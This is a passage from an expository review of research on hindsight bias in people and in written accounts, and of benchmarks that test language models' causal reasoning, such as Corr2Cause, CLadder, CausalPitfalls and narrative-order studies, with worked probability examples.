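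An explanation can add to hindsight bias even when it mentions a different outcome. The counterfactual "If she had trained harder, she would have won the match" may be true, but Roese and Vohs find that counterfactuals of this kind tend to make the defeat look more inevitable, because poor training explains it so well. A tester therefore can't assume that an answer containing a counterfactual is free of hindsight bias.

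Von der Beck's study of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 suggests that a story people have come to find plausible can distort their memory of earlier judgments much as knowing the outcome does. Days after the plane disappeared in March 2014, participants assigned probabilities to four explanations. A year later, 100 of them answered again. The plane was still missing, and no new information had emerged about what had happened on board. One group of 42 gave their current opinion, and their estimate for a technical failure had risen from 20% to 50%. The other 58 tried to reproduce their original estimates. They had given technical failure 21% on average, but now remembered giving it 41%. Many of the original participants did not return, but von der Beck found a similar pattern in a laboratory study with an invented missing ferry.

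### A flood in Duluth

Negligence law requires people to ignore what they know about an outcome. A defendant is liable for failing to take a precaution only if it was reasonable given what the defendant could have known beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can make this judgment after an accident.

In one experiment, 76 Stanford students heard a recording of about 30 minutes, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. An operator on duty through the winter could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so hiring the operator was justified only if the yearly probability of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Witnesses gave nearly the same testimony in every version. They said, for example, that the river had reached dangerous levels in five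 of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the bridge.

In the foresight condition, students heard a recording of a planning meeting, and 6 of 25 (24%) voted to hire the operator. In the hindsight condition, students heard a recording of a trial. The city had not hired an operator, a barge and ice had blocked the river during the first winter, and a bakery had flooded. In this group, 15 of 26 students (58%) found the city liable. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. In that group, 14 of 25 (56%) found the city liable.

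Kamin and Rachlinski caution that the setting may account for part of the difference, because a trial encourages people to look for someone to blame and a planning meeting does not. They also note that students who reached the same decision gave similar probability estimates in foresight and hindsight. Some may have decided on liability first and then picked a probability on the matching side of 10%.

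Professional training does not seem to remove hindsight bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016), summarized in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, gave 84 German judges a criminal case either with or without its outcome. Judges who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The judges in the study were fairly junior, with one to eight years of trial experience, and earlier studies of judges had given inconsistent results.

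### When an outcome should change the estimate

People who raise their estimate of an event's probability after learning that it happened are not always biased. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn containing red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, replacing each one, and gets two of each colour, so the chance that the next ball is blue seems to be 50%. The fifth ball is blue, which is evidence that the urn contains more blue balls than red. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule raises the estimated chance of drawing blue from 1/2 to 4/7, or about 57%. But if the urn was known to contain equal numbers of each, the fifth draw adds no information about the proportions and the estimate should stay at 50%.

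An outcome should therefore change an estimate of how likely the event was, given everything known now, to the extent that it reveals conditions nobody knew about. It does not change what a well-informed person should have said beforehand. For the fifth draw, the right estimate beforehand was 50%, whichever ball came out.

The Duluth flood raises both questions. Suppose the city's engineers had put the yearly probability of a flood at 5%, based on evidence roughly equivalent to a record of one flood in 20 winters. A flood the next winter would make the record two in 21, or 9.5%, which is almost enough to justify an operator. If their evidence was equivalent to five floods in 100 winters, the new estimate would be six in 101, or about 6%. The city may therefore have good reason to reconsider before the following winter, even if it was not negligent before the flood. The students' verdict form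 asked for the probability of a flood "in any year", so some of those who gave higher estimates may have been learning legitimately from the flood. The finding of liability is harder to defend this way, because the judge had told the students to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

The same distinction applies to Fischhoff's experiments. He admitted that the shifts in his first experiment could reflect what students had learned from the outcome, since nobody knows the true probability of a British victory in 1814. The second experiment is better evidence of an error because students had to say what they would have answered without knowing the outcome, and their responses could be compared with those of students who hadn't been told it. The memory design gives an even clearer standard because each person's recollection can be checked against their own recorded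 forecast.

Even a real error can be a side effect of useful learning. Groß and colleagues (2023) taught people the true values of some objects after they had estimated them. People's memories of their estimates moved towards the truth, but they also became better at estimating new objects. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate this work.

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2022) tested whether people think an outcome should affect their judgments, using ten experiments with 2,043 participants in total. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens for her workers. People who read that a flood then killed a worker and his two children considered a flood more probable, and the farmer more negligent, than people who read that the river stayed low. When each participant judged both endings,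 the difference was much smaller. Many of them, on reflection, evidently did not think the ending justified a different judgment.

### What reduces the bias in people

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies in which asking people to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers also failed. More thought may not help either. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that hindsight bias comes from effortful causal reasoning and that it does not occur when people lack the mental resources to make sense of an event.

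The best-supported remedy is to make people argue for outcomes that did not occur. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms, considered several possible diagnoses and learned which was correct. Those who had to give a reason each diagnosis might have been correct showed less hindsight bias, but still showed some. The judge in the Duluth trial only asked the students to think about alternatives, and they may not have done so. Roese and Vohs advise asking for no more than two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may conclude that nothing else could have happened.

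Kneer and Skoczeń compared three remedies. Asking participants for a probability before revealing the outcome somewhat reduced the effect of knowing it, as did making them consider alternatives. The most effective remedy was to have an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand. This leaves people with little to estimate, but it requires a sound figure, which rarely exists for a bankruptcy or an election. Another option is to withhold the outcome. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest that an expert witness in a malpractice case could receive only the information that the doctor had at the time.

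### Hindsight in Wikipedia and in training text

Hindsight bias can also affect written accounts, which matters for language models because they learn from them. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so researchers can study this bias by comparing versions from before and after an event.

One such comparison, by Oeberst and colleagues in 2017, found that articles revised after a disaster could make it seem more likely and more foreseeable than earlier versions did. Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) note in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* that the effect did not appear for other kinds of events, such as elections. They also found less bias in Wikipedia than in individual people.

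Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view and verifiable sources, but von der Beck points out that an article can satisfy the sourcing rule and still be one-sided. A writer who looks only for causes that fit the outcome may find a reliable source for each. Von der Beck asked 176 people to write a Wikipedia-style article about an invented dam in Spain. All received the same eleven short news items, but only some learned that the dam had collapsed. Participants with more hindsight bias wrote more biased articles, and in a further experiment, reading a biased article increased the readers' own bias.

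These results show that hindsight bias can pass from a writer into a text and from the text to a human reader, which makes it more plausible that a language model could acquire the bias from its training text. But the Wikipedia evidence is mainly about disasters, and training collections also contain forecasts and news reports written before the outcome was known. The bias also may not transfer to a model in the same way, because a model learns to predict words across a vast number of texts, whereas a person who reads about a dam forms a belief about that dam.

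None of these studies involved training a model. Researchers could test the connection directly by training two otherwise identical models, one on accounts distorted by hindsight and the other on balanced accounts of the same events. They could then compare the probabilities each model assigns to the outcomes of new cases.

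## Questions about correlation and causation with a computable answer

In real cases, we can't observe what would have happened under different circumstances, but a tester can invent cases where the answer is known. If the tester specifies which factors influence which others, and how strongly, a computer can calculate the right answer to a causal question and compare the model's answer with it. Researchers have built such tests from causal diagrams (usually called causal graphs) and from simple tables of counts.

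### Corr2Cause

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a collection of about 208,000 questions. In each, a model is told which variables are correlated and decides whether a causal claim follows. To write the questions, a program draws every distinct causal graph with two to six variables and works out which pairs of variables would be correlated and which would be independent. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Several graphs often produce the same pattern, so a claim counts as valid only if it is true in all of them.

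One item describes three variables, A, B and C, with nothing else influencing them. A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B. Does it follow that A directly affects C?

Since A and B are independent, no arrow joins them. A must then have an arrow to or from C, or it could not correlate with C, and the same is true of B. That leaves four possible graphs:

- A → C → B
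- B → C → A
- A ← C → B
- A → C ← B

In the first two graphs, A and B would be correlated because one influences the other through C. In the third, they would be correlated because C influences both. A and B are independent only in the last graph, which contains an arrow from A to C, so the claim is valid.

The answer reverses if A and B correlate but become independent once C is held fixed. The first three graphs then fit and the last does not. A affects C in only one of those three, so the claim is invalid.

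Rewriting an item in everyday language can easily make its answer unprovable. Jin and colleagues also had GPT-4 turn the original item into a story, with junk food as A, television as B and obesity as C. The story leaves out the statement that nothing else is involved, so the conclusion no longer follows. Poverty, for example, might lead people to eat junk food and separately make them more likely to become obese.

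Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a model that always says "no" is right 85% of the time. The researchers therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted claims that are valid) with recall (the share of valid claims that the model accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with low precision wrongly accepts many claims, and one with low recall wrongly rejects many. In 2023 GPT-4 had both problems. Its F1 was 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for coin-flipping, and the best of the 17 models tested reached 33. Training on Corr2Cause questions raised one small model's score to 95, but the score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims and to 68 when they renamed the variables, which suggests that the model had learned the wording along with, or instead of, the reasoning.

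Later researchers got better results by telling models how to solve the problem. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for inferring causal graphs from correlations. This improved the results of five models, and the improvement held when the wording changed. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tries a similar approach on reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. It uses either one prompt or a sequence of four.

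| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 21% | 48% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 53% | 82% | 65 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 70% | 63% | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 73% | 88% | 80 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 91% | 78% | 84 |

With four prompts, o3-mini was almost perfect at finding which variables an arrow joins and spotting arrows that meet, as in A → C ← B. Most of its errors came at the end, when it had to check the claim against every graph that still fitted. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. Even the single prompt named the PC algorithm and listed its steps, so the scores show that the models could carry out a suitable method, which is easier than recognizing that the problem calls for one.

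### CLadder

Zhijing Jin also led the team that released CLadder in 2023. Its yes-or-no questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each CLadder item has a causal graph, a query, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns the problem into ordinary language.

In an invented item of the same type, age affects both whether people take a drug and whether they recover. The drug also affects recovery, and no other factors are involved. Half the population is young.

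| Age group | Share taking the drug | Recover without the drug | Recover with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Old | 20% | 40% | 30% |

A question at the level of association might be whether people who take the drug are more likely to recover than people who don't. Of those who take it, 80% are young, and of those who do not, 20% are:

- P(recovery | drug) = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62
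- P(recovery | no drug) = 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.48

The answer is yes, by 14 percentage points. At the level of intervention, the question is whether giving everyone the drug would make recovery more likely. Half of "everyone" is young, whatever people would have chosen for themselves:

- P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50
- P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60

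The answer is now no, because the drug lowers the recovery rate by 10 points. It looks helpful only because young people take it more often and recover more often anyway. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The CLadder paper suggested that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causality. Newer models score much higher. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used the program behind CLadder to generate 9,866 new items. GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% correctly and GPT-4 71.0%. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 reached 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%.

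However, Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities and the presence of words like "increase", and it scored 86.8%. Comparing the first two percentages is enough to answer many questions about the effect of a treatment. This shortcut also gives the right answer about intervention in the invented drug item, where the percentages are 80% and 70%. For one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "does X affect Y" or "does X not affect Y". CLadder's items have been copied widely online, so newer models may have learned such patterns in training.

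Some of their other experiments are harder to interpret. Deleting the background and the causal graph lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, but a model could often guess the graph from the story, as a person would when reading about age, a drug and recovery. When the researchers deleted probabilities that the calculation needs, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned would have fallen to 50%, but a model might calculate when it has the numbers and guess from the story when it doesn't. A more worrying result is that GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly until the researchers changed "hard-working" to "-working", after which it was almost always wrong.

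They also tried CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names, on which every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. If the models could reason causally in general, they should have done much better. But with reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on CLadder and 50.3% on CounterBench. That gap is strange, and ambiguous questions or a faulty answer key could also produce it. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, which suggests that CounterBench has exploitable patterns of its own.

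*CausalDS* (2026) tests newer models on causal data analysis, including tasks where the data cannot support an answer. When the only difficulty was a measurable confounder, models passed about 95% of tasks on average. Pass rates varied much more between models on tasks involving an instrument, which is something that shifts the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through it, such as a lottery for places on a training course. When an instrument was present, models often claimed an effect that the data could not establish. Overall pass rates ranged from about 30% to 95% on a realistic set of tasks and from about 30% to 100% on a hard set. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on both.

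On front-door problems, many models made the opposite error and said that an effect could not be calculated when it could. In these problems, a hidden confounder affects both cause and outcome, but the cause works entirely through a measured intermediate step that the confounder does not directly affect. The average pass rate was 40.8%, though GPT-6 Astra reached 86.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 83.3%. The best current models therefore have considerable skill in formal causal reasoning, and the shortcuts in CLadder cannot account for all of it.

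### Tables in which nothing happened

Psychologists have a simpler test, the contingency judgment task. People see a series of cases in which a possible cause is present or absent and an outcome does or does not follow. They then rate how effective the cause is. The cases fall into four cells, as in this example:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

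The usual measure of association is

ΔP = P(outcome given cause) − P(outcome without cause)

If 40 of 100 people who took a pill recovered, and 40 of 100 who didn't take it also recovered, the difference in recovery rates is 40/100 − 40/100 = 0. People often still rate such a pill as somewhat effective, an error psychologists call an illusion of causality. This may be because the 40 people who took it and recovered are easy to notice.

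In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 medical cases in which ΔP was zero. Each case listed 20 to 100 patients, and the models rated the treatment from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective"). GPT-4o-Mini's ratings averaged 76, and 0% were exactly zero; Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged 41, with 4.6% at zero; and Gemini 1.5 Pro's averaged 33, with 20.5% at zero. Invented treatments such as "Glimber" got ratings at least as high as real ones, so the models were not just relying on stored medical knowledge.

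Carro and colleagues count any rating above zero as an illusion, which is too strict. If five of ten treated patients and five of ten untreated patients recover, ΔP is zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −44 to +44 percentage points. The rating scale doesn't go below zero to allow for a harmful treatment, so uncertainty can only push the rating up. An average of 76 is much too high for uncertainty to explain. But the models had to reply with only a number, without counting the patients first, and all three date from 2024. The result, though good evidence about their snap judgments, is therefore weak evidence about what a current model would conclude after making the table.

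An earlier version of the study, by Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), also tested cases in which the supposed effect came first. Its 100 items were about superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. In each item, one person's testimony indicated that the outcome had begun before its supposed cause, and another's suggested a more ordinary cause. When the models were asked how likely the outcome was given the supposed cause, GPT-4o-Mini's answers averaged 57, Claude's 27 and Gemini's 14.

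This question covers only the first term of ΔP, the probability of bad luck after breaking a mirror. People may have bad luck whether or not they break a mirror, so a rating above zero does not imply that breaking one causes bad luck. The researchers would also have needed the models' estimate for people who had not broken a mirror to detect an illusion.

### CausalPitfalls

All these tests make it fairly obvious which difficulty they are testing. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies how much help the model gets. Its test, CausalPitfalls, has 75 questions, five for each of 15 challenges, which include Simpson's paradox, selection bias and the direction of cause and effect. The simulated datasets contain more than 500 cases each. The easiest question about Simpson's paradox names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox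 is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

Ten models answered in two ways, either directly from the raw data or by writing code to analyse the data and interpreting the output. GPT-4o marked the answers using a detailed rubric. On 150 answers that three statistics students also marked, its scores differed from theirs by an average of 11% of the available marks.

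The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 40.72% of the marks when answering directly and 43.03% with code. Code helped GPT-4.1 more, raising its score from 25% to 37%, but the small model Mistral-7B fell from 14% to 8%, partly because its programs often failed. o4-mini's score also varied with how much help the questions gave. Answering directly, it scored 61% on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. With code it scored 57% and 33%, so better arithmetic recovered only some of the drop between them.

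Part of the fall may come from the marking. The rubric for Simpson's paradox gives full marks only to answers that identify the confounder, describe the subgroups and say that the overall figures are misleading. A model that correctly says the drug is harmful, but does so briefly, would lose marks for omitting details the question never asked for. Still, a user can't check an explanation that leaves out the confounder.

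Du and colleagues also gave some models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands, where men had a higher overall success rate. The models attributed the gap to gender bias or to Simpson's paradox. According to the statistical analysis the researchers followed, the data supported neither conclusion, and the differences within disciplines could be due to chance. The answer is less certain than in a simulation because it depends on that analysis being right.

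### Naming rival causes and weighing them

Real explanations often depend on a confounder that nobody has listed. In the Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial for men who had survived a heart attack, men who did not take their placebo regularly had a death rate 13.1 percentage points higher than men who did. Since a placebo has no active ingredient, the most likely explanation is that the two groups differed in other ways. The researchers' adjustments in 1980 reduced the gap to 9.4 points, and a modern reanalysis with better-chosen confounders reduced it to 2.5.

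Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, used this history to test whether models can recognize confounders. They took 172 variables. Experts had selected some of these as confounders in three earlier studies, and another 60 or so, such as administrative records, were very unlikely to be confounders. They asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly whether each variable was a confounder. They also asked indirectly, with separate questions about the variable's relation to taking the medicine and to mortality.

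The models labelled 59% to 72% of the variables as confounders in the direct version and 82% to 94% in the indirect one. They were only slightly more likely to choose the variables that experts had identified as confounders than the other variables, and their answers changed when the researchers reordered the options. Calling almost every variable a confounder will seem cautious, but it does little to help a reader identify the actual confounders.

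The comparison with experts is a little unfair because the experts knew that the trial concerned heart patients and a placebo, while the models read only about "a certain medication X". The indirect version also counted a variable as a confounder if the model said it was statistically related to both treatment and death but caused neither, which inflates the totals.

Once someone has suggested a confounder, the next step is to ask whether it could be strong enough. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues put a number on this for smoking in 1959. A hidden factor entirely responsible for smokers' ninefold risk of lung cancer would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, extends the idea. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to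 explain away an observed risk ratio RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 3.6, E = 3.6 + √(3.6 × 2.6) ≈ 6.66. If the ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first, so 0.80 becomes 1.25 and E ≈ 1.81.

Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, tested four models on 11 E-values from published studies, without giving them the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 11 right, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. The models also rated how likely hidden confounding was to explain each result, using the labels "unlikely", "possibly" and "highly likely". The three accurate models rated it "unlikely" for an E-value of 4.25 and mostly "highly likely" for values below 1.4, while DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time.

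The models were more cautious than the scientists about ruling out confounding in one case. A study of lung disease reported E-values of 2.02 for maternal smoking and 1.83 for household smoking, and the researchers thought it not very plausible that confounding could explain those results. All four models answered "possibly" for both.

These verdicts could be based on the size of the E-value alone. A better test would keep the E-value fixed and vary the setting, so that a confounder of the required strength is well known in one case and hard to imagine in another. Xiang and colleagues asked for three possible confounders in each study and found the suggestions plausible. But Huntington-Klein and Murray's results show why that is not enough. A model that accepts nearly any variable as a confounder would also suggest plausible ones.

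### Why a high score may not carry over

Models that score well on these tests can calculate adjusted effects and E-values, and the best ones can often tell whether the data allow an answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder and similar tests supply all the information needed for the inference, so they measure "execution accuracy". These tests also name the possible cause, and their wording usually makes clear that the problem is about causation.

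Someone who asks a chatbot "Why did crashes fall after the new speed limit?" provides none of this help, such as a causal graph or figures for a second city. They mention one possible cause and assume there is an explanation. A model that correctly subtracts one city's drop from the other's when given both might never mention that a comparison is needed when it doesn't have those figures. The direct score of o4-mini fell from 61% to 18% as the hints disappeared, which suggests that this gap can be large. Even the hardest question in CausalPitfalls came with a dataset, which the chatbot user's question lacks.

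Most of the tests also ask about general effects, and knowing a general effect is not enough to establish what caused a particular case. A test of explanations therefore has to include single events and open questions, and record whether the model looks for a comparison without being reminded.

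## Tests that set a plausible story against the evidence

A model can score well on tests such as CLadder without having to choose between the evidence and a more familiar account. Researchers can force that choice by writing conflict cases, in which the stated evidence supports one answer but the order in which events are told, the vocabulary or common knowledge suggests another. A model whose accuracy drops in these cases was relying at least partly on the misleading cue. That can be reasonable, because common knowledge is often good evidence, as the Bayesian examples showed, and it may be sensible to doubt a strange claim in a short passage. These tests are therefore convincing only if a reasonable reader would give the answer marked as correct.

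### Stories told backwards

For *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) built about 2,500 stories from causal chains. They had a language model list random events, joined some of them into a chain such as art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser, and asked the model to write one sentence for each link. Each sentence had to make clear that the second event would not have happened without the first. The sentences follow the chain in a forward story and run backward in a reverse story, which first explains that a wine tasting made the fundraiser possible and then that the exhibition led to the tasting. The researchers gave a model the finished story and asked whether one event had caused another, directly or indirectly.

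GPT-4o did very well on stories that told causes before effects. Its accuracy fell when the order was reversed, and fell further as the causal chains grew longer, because the model often took whichever event came earlier in the text to be the cause. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving worked examples made little difference, even though one of the examples was in reverse order.

The events were random, so common knowledge gave little help either way, and the sentences stated the causes explicitly. The order of telling is therefore the most likely reason for the drop. Some of the researchers, without seeing the chains, reconstructed the correct order for 98 of 100 sampled stories. This shows that the stories were clear, but it is not quite a human score on the same task, because the researchers rebuilt whole chains rather than answering isolated yes-or-no questions.

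*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) likewise found some models less accurate when a text mentioned the effect before the cause, especially if it only implied the causal link. Evidence on newer models is less direct. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested time order, not causation, by asking GPT-6-Luna and three other models which of two events in a narrative had happened first. GPT-6-Luna was right for 44% of pairs when the text mentioned the events in the order they happened, but only 28% when it reversed them. Reversed pairs may differ in other ways, though, and the study found no significant effect of reversal in any model after controlling for the correct answer and the distance between the events in the text. When it controlled only for distance, it found that order cues mattered for the other three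 models but not for GPT-6-Luna.

Wording can also affect a causal judgment for good reasons. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) gave models stories with a surprising event and two possible causes. Models were more likely to name an event as the cause when the verb presented it as still going on, and so are people. Suppose a character either "was moving a piano" or "had moved a piano" before a loud noise. The move is more likely to have caused the noise if it was still in progress, so this looks like ordinary comprehension. A tester who changes the wording of a story has to make sure the change carries no information about the cause.

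### Learning from time order alone

A text can mention events in a different order from the one in which they happened, as in "the flood followed the storm", which mentions the later event first. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, studied these two orders separately. They fine-tuned three Llama 2 models (Meta, 2023), with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on statements about 100 events with names such as "event4" and "event9". A hidden causal diagram linked some of the events, but the statements in the main experiment gave only their order in time.

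When every statement mentioned the earlier event first, the smallest model learned little besides word order. It picked the correct causal link for 93% of pairs when the researchers worded it "event4 causes event9", but for only 2% when they worded it "event9 is caused by event4". Putting the later event first in about a tenth of the statements was enough to reduce this reliance on word order.

The researchers then mixed the word order thoroughly, so that only the order of the events in time was informative. The smallest model correctly ruled out the later event as a cause of the earlier one for 77% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But when given three options (the earlier event caused the later, the later caused the earlier, or neither caused the other), all three models chose the first more than a third of the time. Joshi and colleagues regard this as the post hoc fallacy, and the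 larger models committed it more often.

Nobody has background knowledge about "event4", so the experiment can't penalize a model for using any. A benchmark of one third is too low, because a model that ruled out backward causation and guessed between the two remaining options would choose "the earlier event caused the later one" half the time. Such guessing doesn't explain why the error grew with size, because the larger models were not significantly better at ruling out backward causation. The options also left out the best answer, that time order alone cannot show whether one event caused the other. Every pair tested was causally linked in the hidden diagram, so the "fallacious" answer was true but unsupported.

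Joshi and colleagues tried to correct a model's assumption that order implies causation by adding explicit statements that some events caused others and that some did not. The model stopped making that assumption, but it then tended to answer "no causal relation" for pairs it had not seen in such statements. This answer was false for these pairs and had no better support than the original assumption.

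In another, more troubling experiment, they trained the smallest model on statements such as "if event4 had not happened, event9 would not have happened". These are much better evidence of causation than time order, yet the model inferred the causal link for only 29% of pairs, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. The larger models did no better than chance. Llama 2 is far behind current models, and the experiment tests what a model learns in training, not how it uses evidence in a prompt. Still, it gives some support to the idea that a model can pick up causal beliefs from patterns in its training text that don't justify those beliefs.

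### Evidence that contradicts stored knowledge

Yamin and colleagues also wrote stories in which familiar causes had unfamiliar effects. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, and her cheerfulness sharpens her mind. The stressful job causes her happiness in the story, but a model that relies on what it learned in training will probably say it doesn't. The researchers told these stories in forward order so that only the conflict with what the model had learned could mislead it, and GPT-4o still did badly.

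The prompt for these stories asked "Did A cause B?" with the story "as context", which leaves it somewhat unclear whether the question is about the story or the real world. A further experiment removed the ambiguity by asking what was true "according to the hypothetical narrative". It drew its chains from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. To find relations that contradicted the model's expectations, the researchers first asked the model, without any story, whether one event typically affects the other and whether such an effect would be atypical. About 5% of the relations did, including a path from streambank erosion to higher prices.

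The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 stories with such conflicts and 100 without. GPT-4o wrote some versions of the stories, and others consist of sentences taken from the web. In the rows marked "graph first", the model had to set out the whole causal chain, and the researchers took its answer from that chain.

| Source of sentences | Method | No conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct question | 99.8% | 67.2% |
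| GPT-4o | Step-by-step reasoning | 99.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | Graph first | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Web pages | Direct question | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| Web pages | Step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Web pages | Graph first | 97.9% | 93.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on direct questions fell from 88% to 61% with GPT-4o's sentences and from 82% to 49% with sentences from the web.

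Some of the errors on web sentences may be reasonable answers. One published chain runs from bankruptcy to bad credit to rejection to anger. In the sentence about credit, a lender rejects a loan application, while in the sentence about anger, a bully with an abusive upbringing is angry at being rejected by other people. These are different rejections, so a careful reader could deny that the bankruptcy caused the anger. Another chain runs from higher prices to reduced demand to lower prices, and a model could reasonably answer that higher prices do not cause lower prices. The stories that GPT-4o wrote are better evidence because each new sentence had to follow from the previous one. The drop there, from 99.8% to 67.2%, is still large. A tester could avoid the problem by assigning causes at random in a simulated system, so that common knowledge would not help a model identify them.

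These results describe models from 2024. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) cites later studies, including one led by Yamin, in which models often went back to real-world assumptions when a hypothetical premise contradicted what they had learned. The closest test of newer models is probably in *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which has 4,145 short passages with multiple-choice questions. *METER* includes a cause and its effect only if three models, including GPT-5, saw the two without the passage and agreed that they had no inherent causal link, so a model has to find the cause in the text. GPT-5 chose the right cause 93.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 93.5%.

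GPT-4o scored 87.9% on the same questions despite doing so badly on the conflicting stories, so the newer models' scores don't show that they have overcome the weakness. The format probably accounts for much of the gap between GPT-4o's two results. Picking the cause of an event from five options is easier than deciding whether a surprising and often indirect link exists. Models also handle an effect they wouldn't have predicted more easily than one that contradicts their predictions.

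Models scored lower on METER when the questions went further beyond the text. On questions about what would have happened if past events had been different, GPT-5 was right 72% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 73%. Li and colleagues found that errors on the simplest questions mostly came from choosing true but irrelevant facts, while errors on the harder ones more often involved departing from the passage.

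### Why drawing the causal graph first helped

The "graph first" method almost removed the effect of conflict in Yamin and colleagues' stories, and it worked equally well on reverse stories. The model received the story and a shuffled list of its events, and had to arrange the events in a single causal chain. It never answered the original question. Instead, the researchers counted a "yes" if the chain placed the stressful job before the happiness.

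The researchers suspect that building the whole graph makes the model attend to the entire story, while a question about only two events makes it more likely to take a shortcut. An experiment with reverse stories supports this. When they gave the model the original story along with its own graph and asked the question again, the improvement disappeared. The model's direct answers about reverse stories also often contradicted the graph it had drawn. This comparison is useful for testers because it can reveal unreliable reasoning even when nobody knows the true causes.

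The instructions also included part of the answer. They said that all the events belonged to one chain, so every pair had to be causally linked and the model only had to find the direction. It couldn't leave out a link that seemed implausible, such as one from a stressful job to happiness. The high scores show that GPT-4o could read the order of causes from the text, which makes the errors in its direct answers harder to attribute to misreading. But they don't show that the method would stop a model from inventing links between unrelated events. In stories where one event had several effects or several causes, drawing the graph did not significantly improve accuracy.

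The method also depends on how plainly a text states its causes. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) asked models to extract causal graphs from real documents. Their F1 scores on documents that mentioned the fewest of the relevant events were about half their scores on those that mentioned the most, and they struggled even with the latter. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe models that are accurate on passages of a few sentences but do much worse when a long text gives an event several causes of different strengths, as most accounts of a bankruptcy or an election do.

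### Related statements and familiar wording

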